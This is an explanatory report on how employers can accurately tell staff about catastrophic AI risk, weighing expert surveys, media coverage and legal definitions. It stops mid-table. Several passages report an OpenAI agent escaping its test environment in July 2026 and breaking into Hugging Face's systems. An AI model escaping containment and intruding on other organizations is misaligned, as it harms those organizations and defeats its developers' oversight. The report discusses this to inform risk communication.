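# Telling Employees About Catastrophic AI Risk Accurately

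## What has to be conveyed, to whom, and what counts as distortion

Risk communication is the exchange of information and opinion about dangers among the people who study them, the people who manage them and the people who live with them. Researchers have worked mainly on nuclear power, floods and storms, chemicals, medicines and epidemics. AI is a recent and difficult addition, because the worst outcomes that specialists discuss have never happened. The audience here is employees who are not specialists. Some work for a company that builds AI, but far more work for one that only uses it. They hear about the danger from their employer, which pays their wages, usually chose the AI tools, and may understand the subject little better than they do.

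Employers have to explain catastrophic AI risk in 2026 because their staff use AI every day, and some of the people who build it, including a researcher who resigned from the developer Anthropic in September, warn publicly that it could kill everyone. *Enjoying your AI?* (Dobson, 2026), a column for Canadian personnel managers, presents those warnings alongside a series of tests in which AI models broke into other organizations' computers.

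Suppose a regional electricity and water utility has 2,000 staff and buys AI agents from an outside supplier. These agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In the control rooms, 150 people watch the network around the clock and would have to take over if an agent went wrong. Another 50 people, in IT and security, control what the agents can access and would respond to an attack. The remaining 1,800 repair lines, read meters, send bills and answer the phone. They have little say over the agents, but they read the news, their neighbours ask them questions, and an attacker would want their passwords.

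### Hazard, risk and the missing frequency

A hazard is something that can cause harm. Risk adds how likely the harm is (its probability) and how bad it would be (its severity). Chlorine at a water works is a hazard; the risk depends on the state of the tanks, the habits of the people who handle it and the number of houses downwind. Readers confuse the two words often enough that a 2019 European law on food safety mentions the problem, and *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* (Maxim, Mazzocchi and colleagues, 2021) advises the European Commission on it. The confusion matters to employers because someone who hears "AI could disable the grid" has learned of a hazard but may well take it for a forecast.

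The simplest way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them. Suppose the utility has 50 small street faults a year and each cuts off 200 customers, for a total of 10,000 lost connections. A region-wide failure that cuts off a million customers and has a 1 percent chance of happening in any year also averages 10,000 a year. No control-room manager would treat the two alike, because crews repair street faults routinely, while the regional failure might also shut down hospitals and water pumps. *High impact low probability events* (McMillan, Pescaroli and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on rare disasters, criticizes simple risk scores because they can rank an extreme event the same as a frequent nuisance. Staff therefore need to hear the probability and the severity separately.

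Some risks can be estimated from recorded deaths. Great Britain's workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), recorded 126 workers killed in work-related incidents in 2025/26, a rate of 0.37 per 100,000. At that average rate, a workforce of 2,000 would have one such death about every 135 years. At the rate for farming, forestry and fishing, 8.09 per 100,000, it would have one about every six years. These estimates can be wrong in ordinary ways, for example because the latest count is provisional.

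Nobody can produce a figure of that kind for a catastrophe caused by AI, and the clean record so far offers very little reassurance. If an event has a fixed chance *p* of happening in any year, the chance of four quiet years in a row is (1 − *p*)⁴, which stays above 5 percent until *p* passes about 53 percent. The four years since ChatGPT brought AI chatbots to a mass public are therefore, taken alone, compatible with a yearly risk of anything from zero to about one in two. In practice *p* is also not fixed, since the systems change every few months. McMillan and colleagues say that past frequency is a poor guide to rare events in general, and that estimates are more useful for comparing dangers than as absolute numbers. Estimates for AI come largely from expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting probability judgements from specialists, and the resulting figures depend on what each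 specialist took "catastrophe" to mean.

### The main routes to catastrophe

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI contributes to harm on a very large scale, but the scale people have in mind varies a good deal. In Dobson's column alone, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has in mind a network of hijacked computers doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, while a member of his staff means the death of all humans. A probability estimated for one of these outcomes can't be used for the other.

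The most familiar route is deliberate misuse. More than 100 independent experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which covers evidence published before December 2025. According to the report, AI systems can find software flaws and write code to exploit them, and in one competition an agent found 77 percent of the flaws in real software. Criminals and state-linked attackers already use such tools, though it is still unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more. A utility is an obvious target because its computers move physical equipment. Specialists also worry that AI could help people make biological or chemical weapons. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make one. It is hard to judge how much the difficulty of getting materials still holds novices back. A message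 that presents both dangers with equal certainty is misleading, because the evidence for cyberattacks is much stronger.

Another worry is that people could lose control of AI systems, with no clear way to regain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stated that the systems of the time lacked the abilities for this but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) reported that in July 2026 an agent belonging to the developer OpenAI got out of its closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was far from a permanent loss of control, since OpenAI found out and published an account. Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but argues that a more capable group of agents, no better aligned with its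 makers' wishes, could have done catastrophic damage. Safety engineers call this kind of event a near miss because it could have caused serious harm but did not.

In the third route, organizations come to depend on AI for something essential and it fails, which can happen without an attacker or a runaway system. Models still invent facts and write faulty code, and agents leave people less time to step in before a mistake does harm. Human checking helps less than one might hope. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct the AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. It also cites a clinical study in which doctors' ability to spot tumours without AI was about 6 percent lower after several months of working with it. One study of doctors doesn't prove anything about control rooms, but it gives the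 utility a reason to ask whether its operators could run the network by hand if the agents stopped.

The last of these routes is closest to the utility's daily work and would directly involve its 150 operators. The 50 IT and security staff are closest to the cyberattack route. Nobody at the utility has any special power over biological weapons, and staff need to know about them as any citizen does.

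### Four forms of distortion

Distortion is a gap, in either direction, between what the evidence supports and what people believe after they receive a message. Its opposite is good calibration, which means people think something is as likely or certain as the evidence makes it. Distortion takes four forms, any of which could appear in an all-staff email from the utility.

| Form | Example sentence | What is wrong with it |
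|---|---|---|
| Understating | "We have tested our AI agents and they are safe." | Tests before use do not reliably predict risk in use. |
| Overstating | "AI is going to bring down the grid; it is only a matter of time." | The evidence supports a possibility, not a certainty. |
| False precision | "The chance of an AI catastrophe by 2035 is 6.4 percent." | No data could support the decimal place, and "catastrophe" has no definition. |
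| Vagueness where something definite is known | "There have been some issues with AI at other companies." | OpenAI has said publicly that its agent broke into a named company. |

Distortion is defined by what people come to believe, so a true sentence can distort. "Our agents have never caused an outage" might be true and still leave employees thinking that the agents cannot cause one. Vagueness is a fault only when a definite answer was available. "Nobody knows how likely this is" is a fair thing to tell employees about human extinction, but it is evasive if they asked whether the agents can open a valve without a person's approval, because the IT department can look that up.

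When specialists disagree, an accurate belief includes the disagreement. An employee who learns the average of ten expert opinions, but not that they were far apart, also has a distorted picture.

### Dread, the unknown and outrage

Even a careful message reaches people who already have their own ways of judging danger. In the 1970s the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues began asking people to rate activities and technologies on qualities such as how new, how deadly and how voluntary they were. Many of the ratings were correlated, and factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few scales behind many related ones, reduced most of the qualities to two scales.

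*Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) describes two scales, dread and unknown. Dread covers lack of control, fatal outcomes, the potential for mass death and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. Unknown covers harms that are invisible, new, poorly understood by science or delayed. Nuclear power scored near the top on dread. Lay people rated the hazards they dreaded more as riskier and wanted them regulated more strictly, whereas experts' ratings followed expected yearly deaths.

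A catastrophe from AI ought to score high on both scales, which would predict alarm, but employees may know AI mainly as a tool that summarizes their meetings. *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies* (Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey, 2025) repeated the original work with 382 people, 24 activities and some newer worries such as fake news. The two scales fit group averages well but individuals only modestly, so they may help an employer guess how a department will react but are a weak guide to any one person. The study also found a very strong inverse relation between perceived benefit and perceived risk. If that carries over to the utility, clerks who find the agents useful will tend to think them safe, and those who resent them will tend to think them dangerous, though a tool can be both useful and dangerous.

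Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, says in *Risk = Hazard + Outrage* (1994) that experts respond to hazard, which is roughly what they mean by risk, while the public responds to outrage. A risk with low hazard and high outrage therefore worries the public and bores experts, and one with high hazard and low outrage does the reverse. Sandman puts the correlation between public concern and actual harm at about 0.2, which means one accounts for some 4 percent of the variation in the other. This claim comes from a one-page handout without data, so it is better read as a rule of thumb than as a measurement. But academic researchers noticed the same puzzle. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) wrote *The Social Amplification of Risk* to explain why risks that experts consider minor often cause great public concern.

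*Twelve Principal Outrage Components* (Sandman, 1991) lists factors that raise or lower outrage, such as whether a risk is voluntary or coerced, familiar or exotic, under one's own control or other people's, and from a trustworthy or untrustworthy source. Staff did not choose the utility's agents and a supplier controls them, which should raise outrage, but the agents are familiar by now and nothing memorable has gone wrong, which should lower it. The hazard there could rise for years without much outrage.

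An employer would be wrong to take the formula as advice to reduce outrage and leave the hazard alone. Employees have good reason to care about several of the components, including fairness and control, and anger over them is not a factual error.

### Informing, persuading and calming

Informing aims to give people beliefs that match the evidence and leaves them to decide what to do. Persuading aims to bring them to a belief or action the speaker has already chosen, and calming aims to make them less worried. Balog‐Way, McComas and Besley (2020) report a similar division between sharing information, changing beliefs and changing behaviour in *The Evolving Field of Risk Communication*, a review of a decade's research. They add that communicators who aim to change behaviour must know the best course of action. Forecasters who tell people to leave before a hurricane usually meet this condition,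 as does a regulator who tells patients to stop taking an unsafe medicine.

The utility does not meet that condition for most catastrophic AI risks. It has no established advice to give a meter reader about loss of control, and specialists themselves disagree about what governments and developers should do. It also has a stake in the answer because it bought the agents. Its messages should therefore be judged by how well they inform employees. Keeping employees calm is a poor goal because a manager who wants a quiet workforce will tend to choose the facts that produce one. Learning the evidence should reduce any fear that goes beyond it, and fear that fits the evidence doesn't need correcting. Persuasion still has a smaller role where the right action is clear. For example, the security team can urge everyone not to give an agent their passwords.

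No message is neutral, because somebody picks the facts, the order and the comparisons, and each choice influences the reader. But some messages are more slanted than others. Without being neutral itself, an employer can check whether readers' beliefs ended up closer to the evidence, and whether colleagues who want more AI and colleagues who want less both accept the message as fair. Risk researchers make a related criticism of the "deficit model", the assumption that lay people disagree with experts only because they lack information. Balog‐Way and colleagues describe a field that has gradually replaced this model with dialogue, partly because the public has knowledge of its own. At the utility, the operators may have noticed things about the agents' behaviour that neither managers nor the supplier have.

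*Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature* raises a more practical objection. This guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many contributors work on threats to humanity's survival, warns that a goal like "inform people about AI risk" is too broad to produce a useful message. It proposes instead informing people in order to move them towards careers that reduce the risk. That suits an advocacy group, whose readers are free to ignore it, but employees cannot so easily ignore the organization that pays them. The warning about breadth is still fair, and the utility can meet it with a narrow goal that informs without advocating, such as "All 150 operators can name the actions an agent may take without human approval."

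## Gathering the evidence on catastrophic AI risk

Published claims about AI catastrophe are easy to mix up. A specialist panel estimated at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe from each of 18 AI risks. Another panel, assuming rapid progress, estimated a 10 percent chance that an AI disaster will kill over a tenth of humanity this century. A senior researcher at Anthropic put the chance of everyone dying within a decade at more than 10 percent. If the utility wrote in an email that "experts put the risk at about 10 percent," it would misreport all three.

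An evidence sheet, a table with one line per claim, keeps such claims apart. The utility fills it in before anyone drafts a message. Each line records the claim, its source, what counts as harm, the time window, the conditions assumed, the spread of views and the source's interest in the answer. Readers need to know who paid for a figure and who gains if people believe it, so recording an interest isn't an accusation. Somebody has to open the original document for every line, which is the slowest part of the job.

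### The Delphi study of June 2026

The most widely repeated of these figures comes from a Delphi study, in which specialists answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and then answer again. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 specialists from 37 countries, of whom 214 finished all three. The study covered 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to weapons, and panelists rated only those they knew about. For each one, they spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was in the five years to late 2030. Fifteen points on the top level meant a 15 percent chance of catastrophe.

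A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or nonfinancial harm on a similar scale, such as a global collapse of democracy.

Panelists rated the risks under two scenarios. "Business as usual" assumes organizations and governments continue their existing practices but add no new AI-specific safeguards. "Pragmatic mitigations" assumes they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had an average probability of catastrophe of at least 10 percent. With mitigations, five were still above 10 percent and all 24 were still at 5 percent or more. Three of the five were at 12 percent (dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm), and two were at 11 percent (inequality and unemployment, and power centralization).

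The risks that panelists rated most severe overall were a slightly different group:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by late 2030, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (an unsafe race between developers) | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
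| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | between 5% and 10% |

These percentages are means, which a few extreme answers can change a lot. Suppose nine specialists put the chance of a disaster at 2 percent and a tenth puts it at 92 percent. The mean is 11 percent, but the median, or middle answer, is 2 percent. Saeri and colleagues report that panelists disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, so the typical panelist may well have given a lower figure than the mean. The intervals in the table don't settle this, because they show how much the mean might vary with a different sample of panelists, which is a much narrower range than the spread of individual opinions.

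The researchers recruited panelists from a database they had compiled, through colleagues' nominations, through a public self-nomination form and through professional networks. Of the 826 people they invited directly or on a colleague's nomination, 163 took part. About 109 others came through the form or the networks. Panelists were well informed, since each needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. But people who fear an AI catastrophe are more likely to volunteer for three rounds of questions about one, and Saeri and colleagues concede that their panel may be more worried than the field as a whole. They also point out that specialists in a subject tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do. The number of raters also varied by risk, from 163 for the risk that nobody can explain an AI system's decisions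 to 34 for environmental harm.

The 24 figures can't be added up, because the risks overlap and share causes. An AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and a reckless race between developers would make several other risks worse. Adding just the 18 risks rated at 10 percent or more would give at least 180 percent, which is impossible for a probability. Treating those 18 as independent would also be a mistake. It gives 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about an 85 percent chance of at least one catastrophe. If the risks overlapped completely, the chance of at least one catastrophe would equal that of the most likely one, 21.5 percent. The published figures are compatible with anything from 21.5 percent to near certainty. Saeri and colleagues never asked for the combined probability, and they warn readers not to infer a high one.

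### From the paper to the headlines

Few managers at the utility will read the paper. Most will see someone else's summary, which leaves out some of the conditions on the paper's findings.

The press office at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where part of the team works, stayed close to the original. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) has both scenarios, the definition of catastrophe and an explicit warning against combining the figures. It leaves out that the percentages are averages, how wide the intervals are, that some panelists nominated themselves and that an Australian bank, Commonwealth Bank, paid for the work. (The bank reviewed the design but had no influence over the data or the analysis, according to Saeri and colleagues.)

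The University of Queensland, the other institution behind the study, published its release, *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), two days later. The release describes business as usual as "If no action is taken to reduce risk", although the scenario assumes that existing safety work continues. It also quotes Michael Noetel, one of the study's leaders, as saying that the experts saw at least a 10 percent probability of catastrophic outcomes "from AI". The figure is valid as a minimum, because the chance of any catastrophe can't be lower than the chance of one particular kind. But most readers will take it as the panel's estimate for AI as a whole, which the panel never gave.

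Airia's *What 272 AI Experts Think You Should Be Worried About* (2026) is a blog post from a company that sells software for managing AI, and it ends with an invitation to book a demonstration. Airia kept the scenarios and the definition and copied the main percentages correctly, but made errors in what it added. It calls the results "calibrated", while Saeri and colleagues say that their values summarize belief and are not calibrated frequencies. Airia also says that a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years is intolerable under ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, and under the AI framework of the American standards body NIST. On this point, Saeri and colleagues' paper cites guidelines for the safety of American dams.

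IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the 18-of-24 result without the business-as-usual condition, though it mentions further down that mitigations lowered every figure. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, written for marketers, is more careful than the MIT release in some ways, since it mentions self-selection and the wide intervals. But it wrongly reports that the panel's most common top concern was fraud and scams. The most common was weapons and cyberattacks, which 26.8 percent of panelists chose.

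By late July the study had reached general news readers. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opens with a one-in-five chance that AI gains dangerous weapons capabilities or causes mass harm "that could kill millions". That sentence omits the scenario and the $100 billion alternative, so readers wouldn't know that the panel's definition also covers purely financial disasters. The headline of International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) continues with the claim that one in five scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities. This mistakes an average probability of about 20 percent for a share of people. The average would be the same if every panelist had answered 20 percent.

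Accounts further removed from the paper were not always less accurate, so the utility can't assume that an official or detailed account is accurate. It should take each figure from the paper itself and copy the conditions into the same line of the sheet.

### What counts as a catastrophe

California has written a very different threshold into law. Its governor signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, according to Plural Policy's *SB 53* (2025). The law applies to developers of "frontier" models, those trained with the most computing power (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An analysis by California Assembly staff shows that an earlier version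 set the number of people at 100, so the figure of 50 was negotiated and doesn't mark a natural boundary.

The Delphi panel's threshold for a catastrophe is 20,000 times higher than California's in deaths and 100 times higher in financial damage. Suppose an attacker used a frontier model, with no meaningful human supervision of the model, to black out the utility's region, and 60 people died. That would be a catastrophe under California's definition. On the panel's scale, 60 deaths are "substantial", the middle of five levels. A blackout across several cities is "severe", one level higher, and "catastrophic" begins at several countries without power. The worst incident the utility could plausibly have on its own would almost certainly not count towards any of the panel's headline percentages.

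California's definition is narrower in another way. It covers only expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, unsupervised conduct that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime, and escape from the control of the developer or user. The danger closest to the control rooms is operators' dependence on AI, which the definition probably leaves out. If an agent recommended opening the wrong valve and a tired operator approved it, the accident probably wouldn't count, however many people it hurt.

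| Source | What counts | Window and conditions | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable harm to society | To late 2030, business as usual | 21.5% (mean) for the likeliest single risk |
| California's law, in AGORA | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | None | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute, harm event | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By the end of 2050 | 62% (median expert) |
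| Forecasting Research Institute, global catastrophe | Over 10% of humanity dead within five years | By 2100, with slow or rapid AI progress | 2% or 10% (median expert) |
| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic | Death of all humans | Within a decade | Over 10% (one person) |

The last three rows come from forecasting panels and from a personal statement, and these deserve different amounts of trust.

### Which evidence deserves the most weight

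Recorded incidents come first, but they have limits. When OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the incident proved that such a thing can happen better than any amount of expert opinion could have. But one break-in is weak evidence about the chance of something a thousand times worse. The utility also has its own log of what the agents got wrong and who caught it, which is evidence nobody else has.

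The next source of evidence is structured panels, both Delphi studies and forecasting panels. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people who predicted accurately in past tournaments. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the survey's ninth wave, from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70 percent and the public 35 percent. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. This finding should interest an electricity and water company more than any other in the survey.

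The institute also asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant, the median expert put the probability at 0.08 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030, those figures rise to 1 percent and 10 percent. Quoting the 10 percent figure without saying that it assumes rapid progress leaves out the condition that makes it five times the slow-progress estimate.

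The institute's figures allow a rough check on the Delphi study. The institute's panelists put the chance of the 50-death or $100 billion event by 2031 at no more than about one in four. The Delphi panel gave nearly as high a probability to a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone, even though its death threshold was 20,000 times higher. Some of the difference may come from the Delphi panel's inclusion of harm to democracy and privacy, or its use of means rather than medians, and some probably comes from who volunteered. The forecasting panel is the better guide to how likely a catastrophe is, because its questions are more precise, it reports medians and it includes people with a tested record. The Delphi study is more useful for choosing which kinds of risk to look at, since nobody else has compared 24 of them on a single scale.

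Forecasting panels also have weaknesses. People who predict next year's elections well may still be wrong about 2050. Estimates here also depend on how catastrophe is defined. Saeri and colleagues note that earlier tournaments, which counted only disasters with around 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030. One of these was a 2022 tournament with 169 forecasters, which Hadshar describes in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute. According to comments under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it had to revise its first report from the standing panel because of a mistake over a question that asked panelists to predict other people's judgements, not the event itself. The panel's ninth wave closed in June, before the Hugging Face break-in, so its forecasts don't reflect that event.

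Personal estimates come last, although they get the most attention. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...". Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which is research on keeping AI systems under human control and consistent with human values. He replied that Coxon's statement was accurate and that his own estimate of the chance was over 10 percent within the next decade. Human Resources Director's *Anthropic researcher quits, warning AI could 'kill us all'* (2026), an article for personnel managers, quotes both. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) omits Hubinger's time window.

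Hubinger is worth taking seriously because people inside a developer see systems that outsiders don't, and because it is awkward to publish a warning that one's own employer lacks a plan. But the figure is one person's estimate, with no stated method or conditions, and nobody can check how Hubinger's earlier estimates turned out. Other statements from the same week include no number. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes the researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", and a reader could take "meaningful" to be 1 percent or 40 percent.

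Opinions about policy belong in a separate column, if they belong on the sheet at all. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. Someone could favour that because they think catastrophe is likely, or because they think it is unlikely but would be unbearable. The result shows that concern is widespread among researchers, but it does not give a probability of catastrophe.

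### What is settled, and the sceptical case

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is useful for a different purpose because it assesses published research instead of collecting guesses. Its finding that attackers already use AI against software can go on the sheet as agreed, with a note that the report leaves open whether attackers or defenders gain more. Its judgement that AI systems could not yet permanently escape human control needs a date beside it, since the report's evidence stops in December 2025.

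The sceptical position needs its own line, from people who hold it. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) set out a careful version in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this ends in superintelligence. But they think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on how quickly models improve. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

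The utility illustrates the argument. An agent might become able to run the whole network next year, but it could not do so until managers trusted it, engineers connected it to the controls, lawyers settled who was liable and somebody granted permission. Each step takes time and gives people a chance to notice problems. Some panelists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey argued similarly that smaller disasters would lead governments to act before anything killed a tenth of humanity. One specialist on the Delphi panel also objected that AI tools cannot yet form goals of their own.

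The argument is strongest for accidents and weakest for attacks, because an intruder with a capable model doesn't need the utility's managers to trust it or its lawyers to approve it. Organizations under cost pressure can also hand out permissions faster than they learn to supervise their use. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call society's ability to withstand AI-related harm the most neglected defence, so a manager who cited them as proof that the danger is invented would be misreporting them.

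### The utility's finished sheet

The sheet below sorts the claims into agreed, disputed and unknown. "Agreed" means that informed people on both sides of the wider argument accept the claim, and "disputed" means that they give different answers or very different numbers. The two unknowns matter most to the 150 operators, and they are the only items the utility can address by itself. It can estimate the first from its network studies and agent logs, and settle the second with a drill.

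| Status | Claim | Source and its interest | What counts as harm | Window and conditions | Spread of views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | Attackers use AI to find and exploit software flaws | *International AI Safety Report 2026*; independent experts | Cyberattacks of any size | Now; evidence to December 2025 | Little dispute about the use, much about whether attackers or defenders gain more |
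| Agreed | An AI agent has escaped a test and broken into another company | OpenAI's account; it has a reputation to protect | An intrusion; nobody hurt | July 2026, in a developer's test | None about whether it happened |
| Disputed | AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | Forecasting Research Institute; its standing rests on its forecasts | As in the claim | By the end of 2050 | Medians: experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% |
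| Disputed | Each of 18 AI risks has at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophe | Saeri and colleagues; a bank paid, and some panelists nominated themselves | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion, or comparable harm | To late 2030 with no new safeguards; with practical ones, five risks stay above 10% | Wide; the figures are means, with no combined estimate |
| Disputed | AI will contribute to the death of over a tenth of humanity | Forecasting Research Institute; as above | As in the claim, within five years | By 2100: 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid | Medians; forecasters differ on whether smaller disasters would prompt action in time |
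| Disputed | There is over a 10% chance that AI kills everyone | Evan Hubinger, in Human Resources Director; works for a developer | Human extinction | Within a decade; no conditions stated | One person's estimate |
| Disputed | Slow change in organizations will hold back AI's effects | Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan; researchers with a public position to defend | AI's effects in general | No end date; assumes capabilities keep improving | Those who expect superintelligence soon disagree |
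| Unknown | How likely the agents are to cause or worsen a regional blackout | No source; the utility chose the agents and the supplier profits from them | A million customers cut off | Next five years, with the agents' current permissions | Nobody has made an estimate |
| Unknown | Whether operators could run the network by hand if the agents stopped | No source; a bad answer would cost the utility money | Loss of power or water | Now, for an outage lasting days | Operators may have views; nobody has asked them |

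## Finding out what employees believe and what they need to decide

The evidence sheet records what specialists think, but the utility also has to find out what its own staff think. A message that repeats what staff already know wastes their time, and one that misses a false belief leaves it uncorrected. Issues in Science and Technology's *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* describes a robust finding that people overestimate how well they understand one another, and do so more when their backgrounds differ more. A head office that bought the agents and a line crew that works alongside them are therefore likely to misread each other, which makes it unreliable for managers to guess what staff believe, as they are tempted to do.

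Fischhoff (2022) remarks that every year some new industry discovers it has a risk problem, and that it can either repeat its predecessors' learning process or start from what they learned. A good starting point for employers is the mental models method, which M. Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman developed. A mental model is a person's own picture of how a hazard arises, does harm and can be stopped. In *Our Mental Models Approach*, Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2012) base the method on the rule that a message should concentrate on what people need to know and don't know yet, a rule they say risk messages break remarkably often.

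### The mental models method

Experts first draw an influence diagram, in which boxes stand for things that can vary and arrows show which of them affect which. Suppose one of the utility's agents wrongly recommends opening a valve. Whether a town loses its water depends on whether an operator has to approve the action, how busy that operator is, and how much months of good recommendations have weakened the operator's habit of checking. How long the town stays without water depends on whether a crew can reach the valve and close it by hand. Each of these gets a box, as does each decision somebody at the utility can make, such as which permissions to grant. Operators should help the engineers draw the diagram.

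The next step is to interview employees. The interviewer opens with a broad request, such as "Tell me what you know about AI and our network", and follows up on whatever the employee raises before introducing any topic from the diagram. These open interviews can reveal beliefs that head office would not have thought to include in a questionnaire. They take a long time to hold and even longer to analyse, but a small number can be enough to find common beliefs. If one operator in ten holds a certain belief, 20 randomly chosen operators have an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of including at least one who holds it, and 30 have a 96 percent chance. Staff may tell a manager what they think the manager wants to hear, so an outsider should conduct the interviews and keep names out of the notes.

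Twenty interviews are too few to show how common a belief is, so the next step is a questionnaire. It asks employees to mark statements from the interviews as true or false, in the interviewees' own words where possible, such as "The agents can't do anything on the network unless one of us clicks approve." The utility can give it to all 150 operators and all 50 IT and security staff. For the other 1,800 employees, a random sample of 300 would estimate each percentage to within about five points, if nearly everyone in the sample answers.

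The writers then compare the staff's answers with the expert diagram and draft a message that addresses the gaps. In *Development and Evaluation of Communications* (2012), Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues warn that interviews and questionnaires typically turn up far more misconceptions than a message of modest length can address, so the utility should begin with those that would change what somebody does. For example, correcting a clerk's belief that an agent is allowed to ask for a password matters more than correcting the belief that AI "understands" emails, because the first could lead the clerk to give a password away. Finally, the writers try the draft on a few people from each group, rewrite it and try again, well before anyone measures what the whole workforce has learned.

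### The radon brochures

The method's best-known trial concerned radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground into houses and can cause lung cancer. A homeowner may know this but believe that radon permanently contaminates a house, which would make testing seem pointless. More facts about cancer would not help that homeowner.

In *Designing Risk Communications*, Atman, Bostrom and colleagues (1994) used the method to produce two radon brochures. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Risk Communications*, Bostrom, Atman and colleagues (1994) compared these two brochures and the official one from the US Environmental Protection Agency. In think-aloud sessions, readers said what they were thinking as they read, so the researchers could find the sentence where someone went wrong. Problem-solving tasks required readers to apply what they had read. A true-false test also let people express how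 unsure they were, which separates those who don't know from those who are confidently wrong. Someone who doesn't know whether an AI agent can open a valve needs a fact, while someone who is sure that it can't needs an explanation of why that is wrong.

An employer who uses only one test of how employees perceive a risk could choose the wrong leaflet. Johnson and Fisher (1989), in *Conventional Wisdom on Risk Communication and Evidence from a Field Experiment*, gave households different versions of information about radon. No version was clearly best, and what seemed to influence people's perception of the risk depended on how the researchers tested that perception.

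Radon is also an easier subject than AI. Scientists know how the gas gets into houses and harms people, a homeowner can buy a test, and a contractor can fix the house, so experts can draw the whole diagram with some confidence. For loss of control over AI, specialists dispute whether some of the arrows exist, and a diagram that left this out would treat one camp's opinion as the truth and everyone else's as a misconception. The utility should trust the method most where the mechanism is understood, as with stolen passwords and tired operators. On loss of control, the utility can still use the method to correct employees' mistakes about what specialists say, but not to settle which specialists are right.

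### What surveys show

Published polls can't replace the interviews, since most cover American adults in general, not one company's staff. They do indicate which beliefs to expect, as long as the reader checks what the pollsters asked. In March 2026 YouGov asked people how concerned they were that "a technology" would end the human race. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters on whether AI would probably make humanity extinct. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covers an online poll of 2,064 adults for the news site Politico, taken a week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out at the end of March.

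| Poll | Date in 2026 | What people agreed to | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
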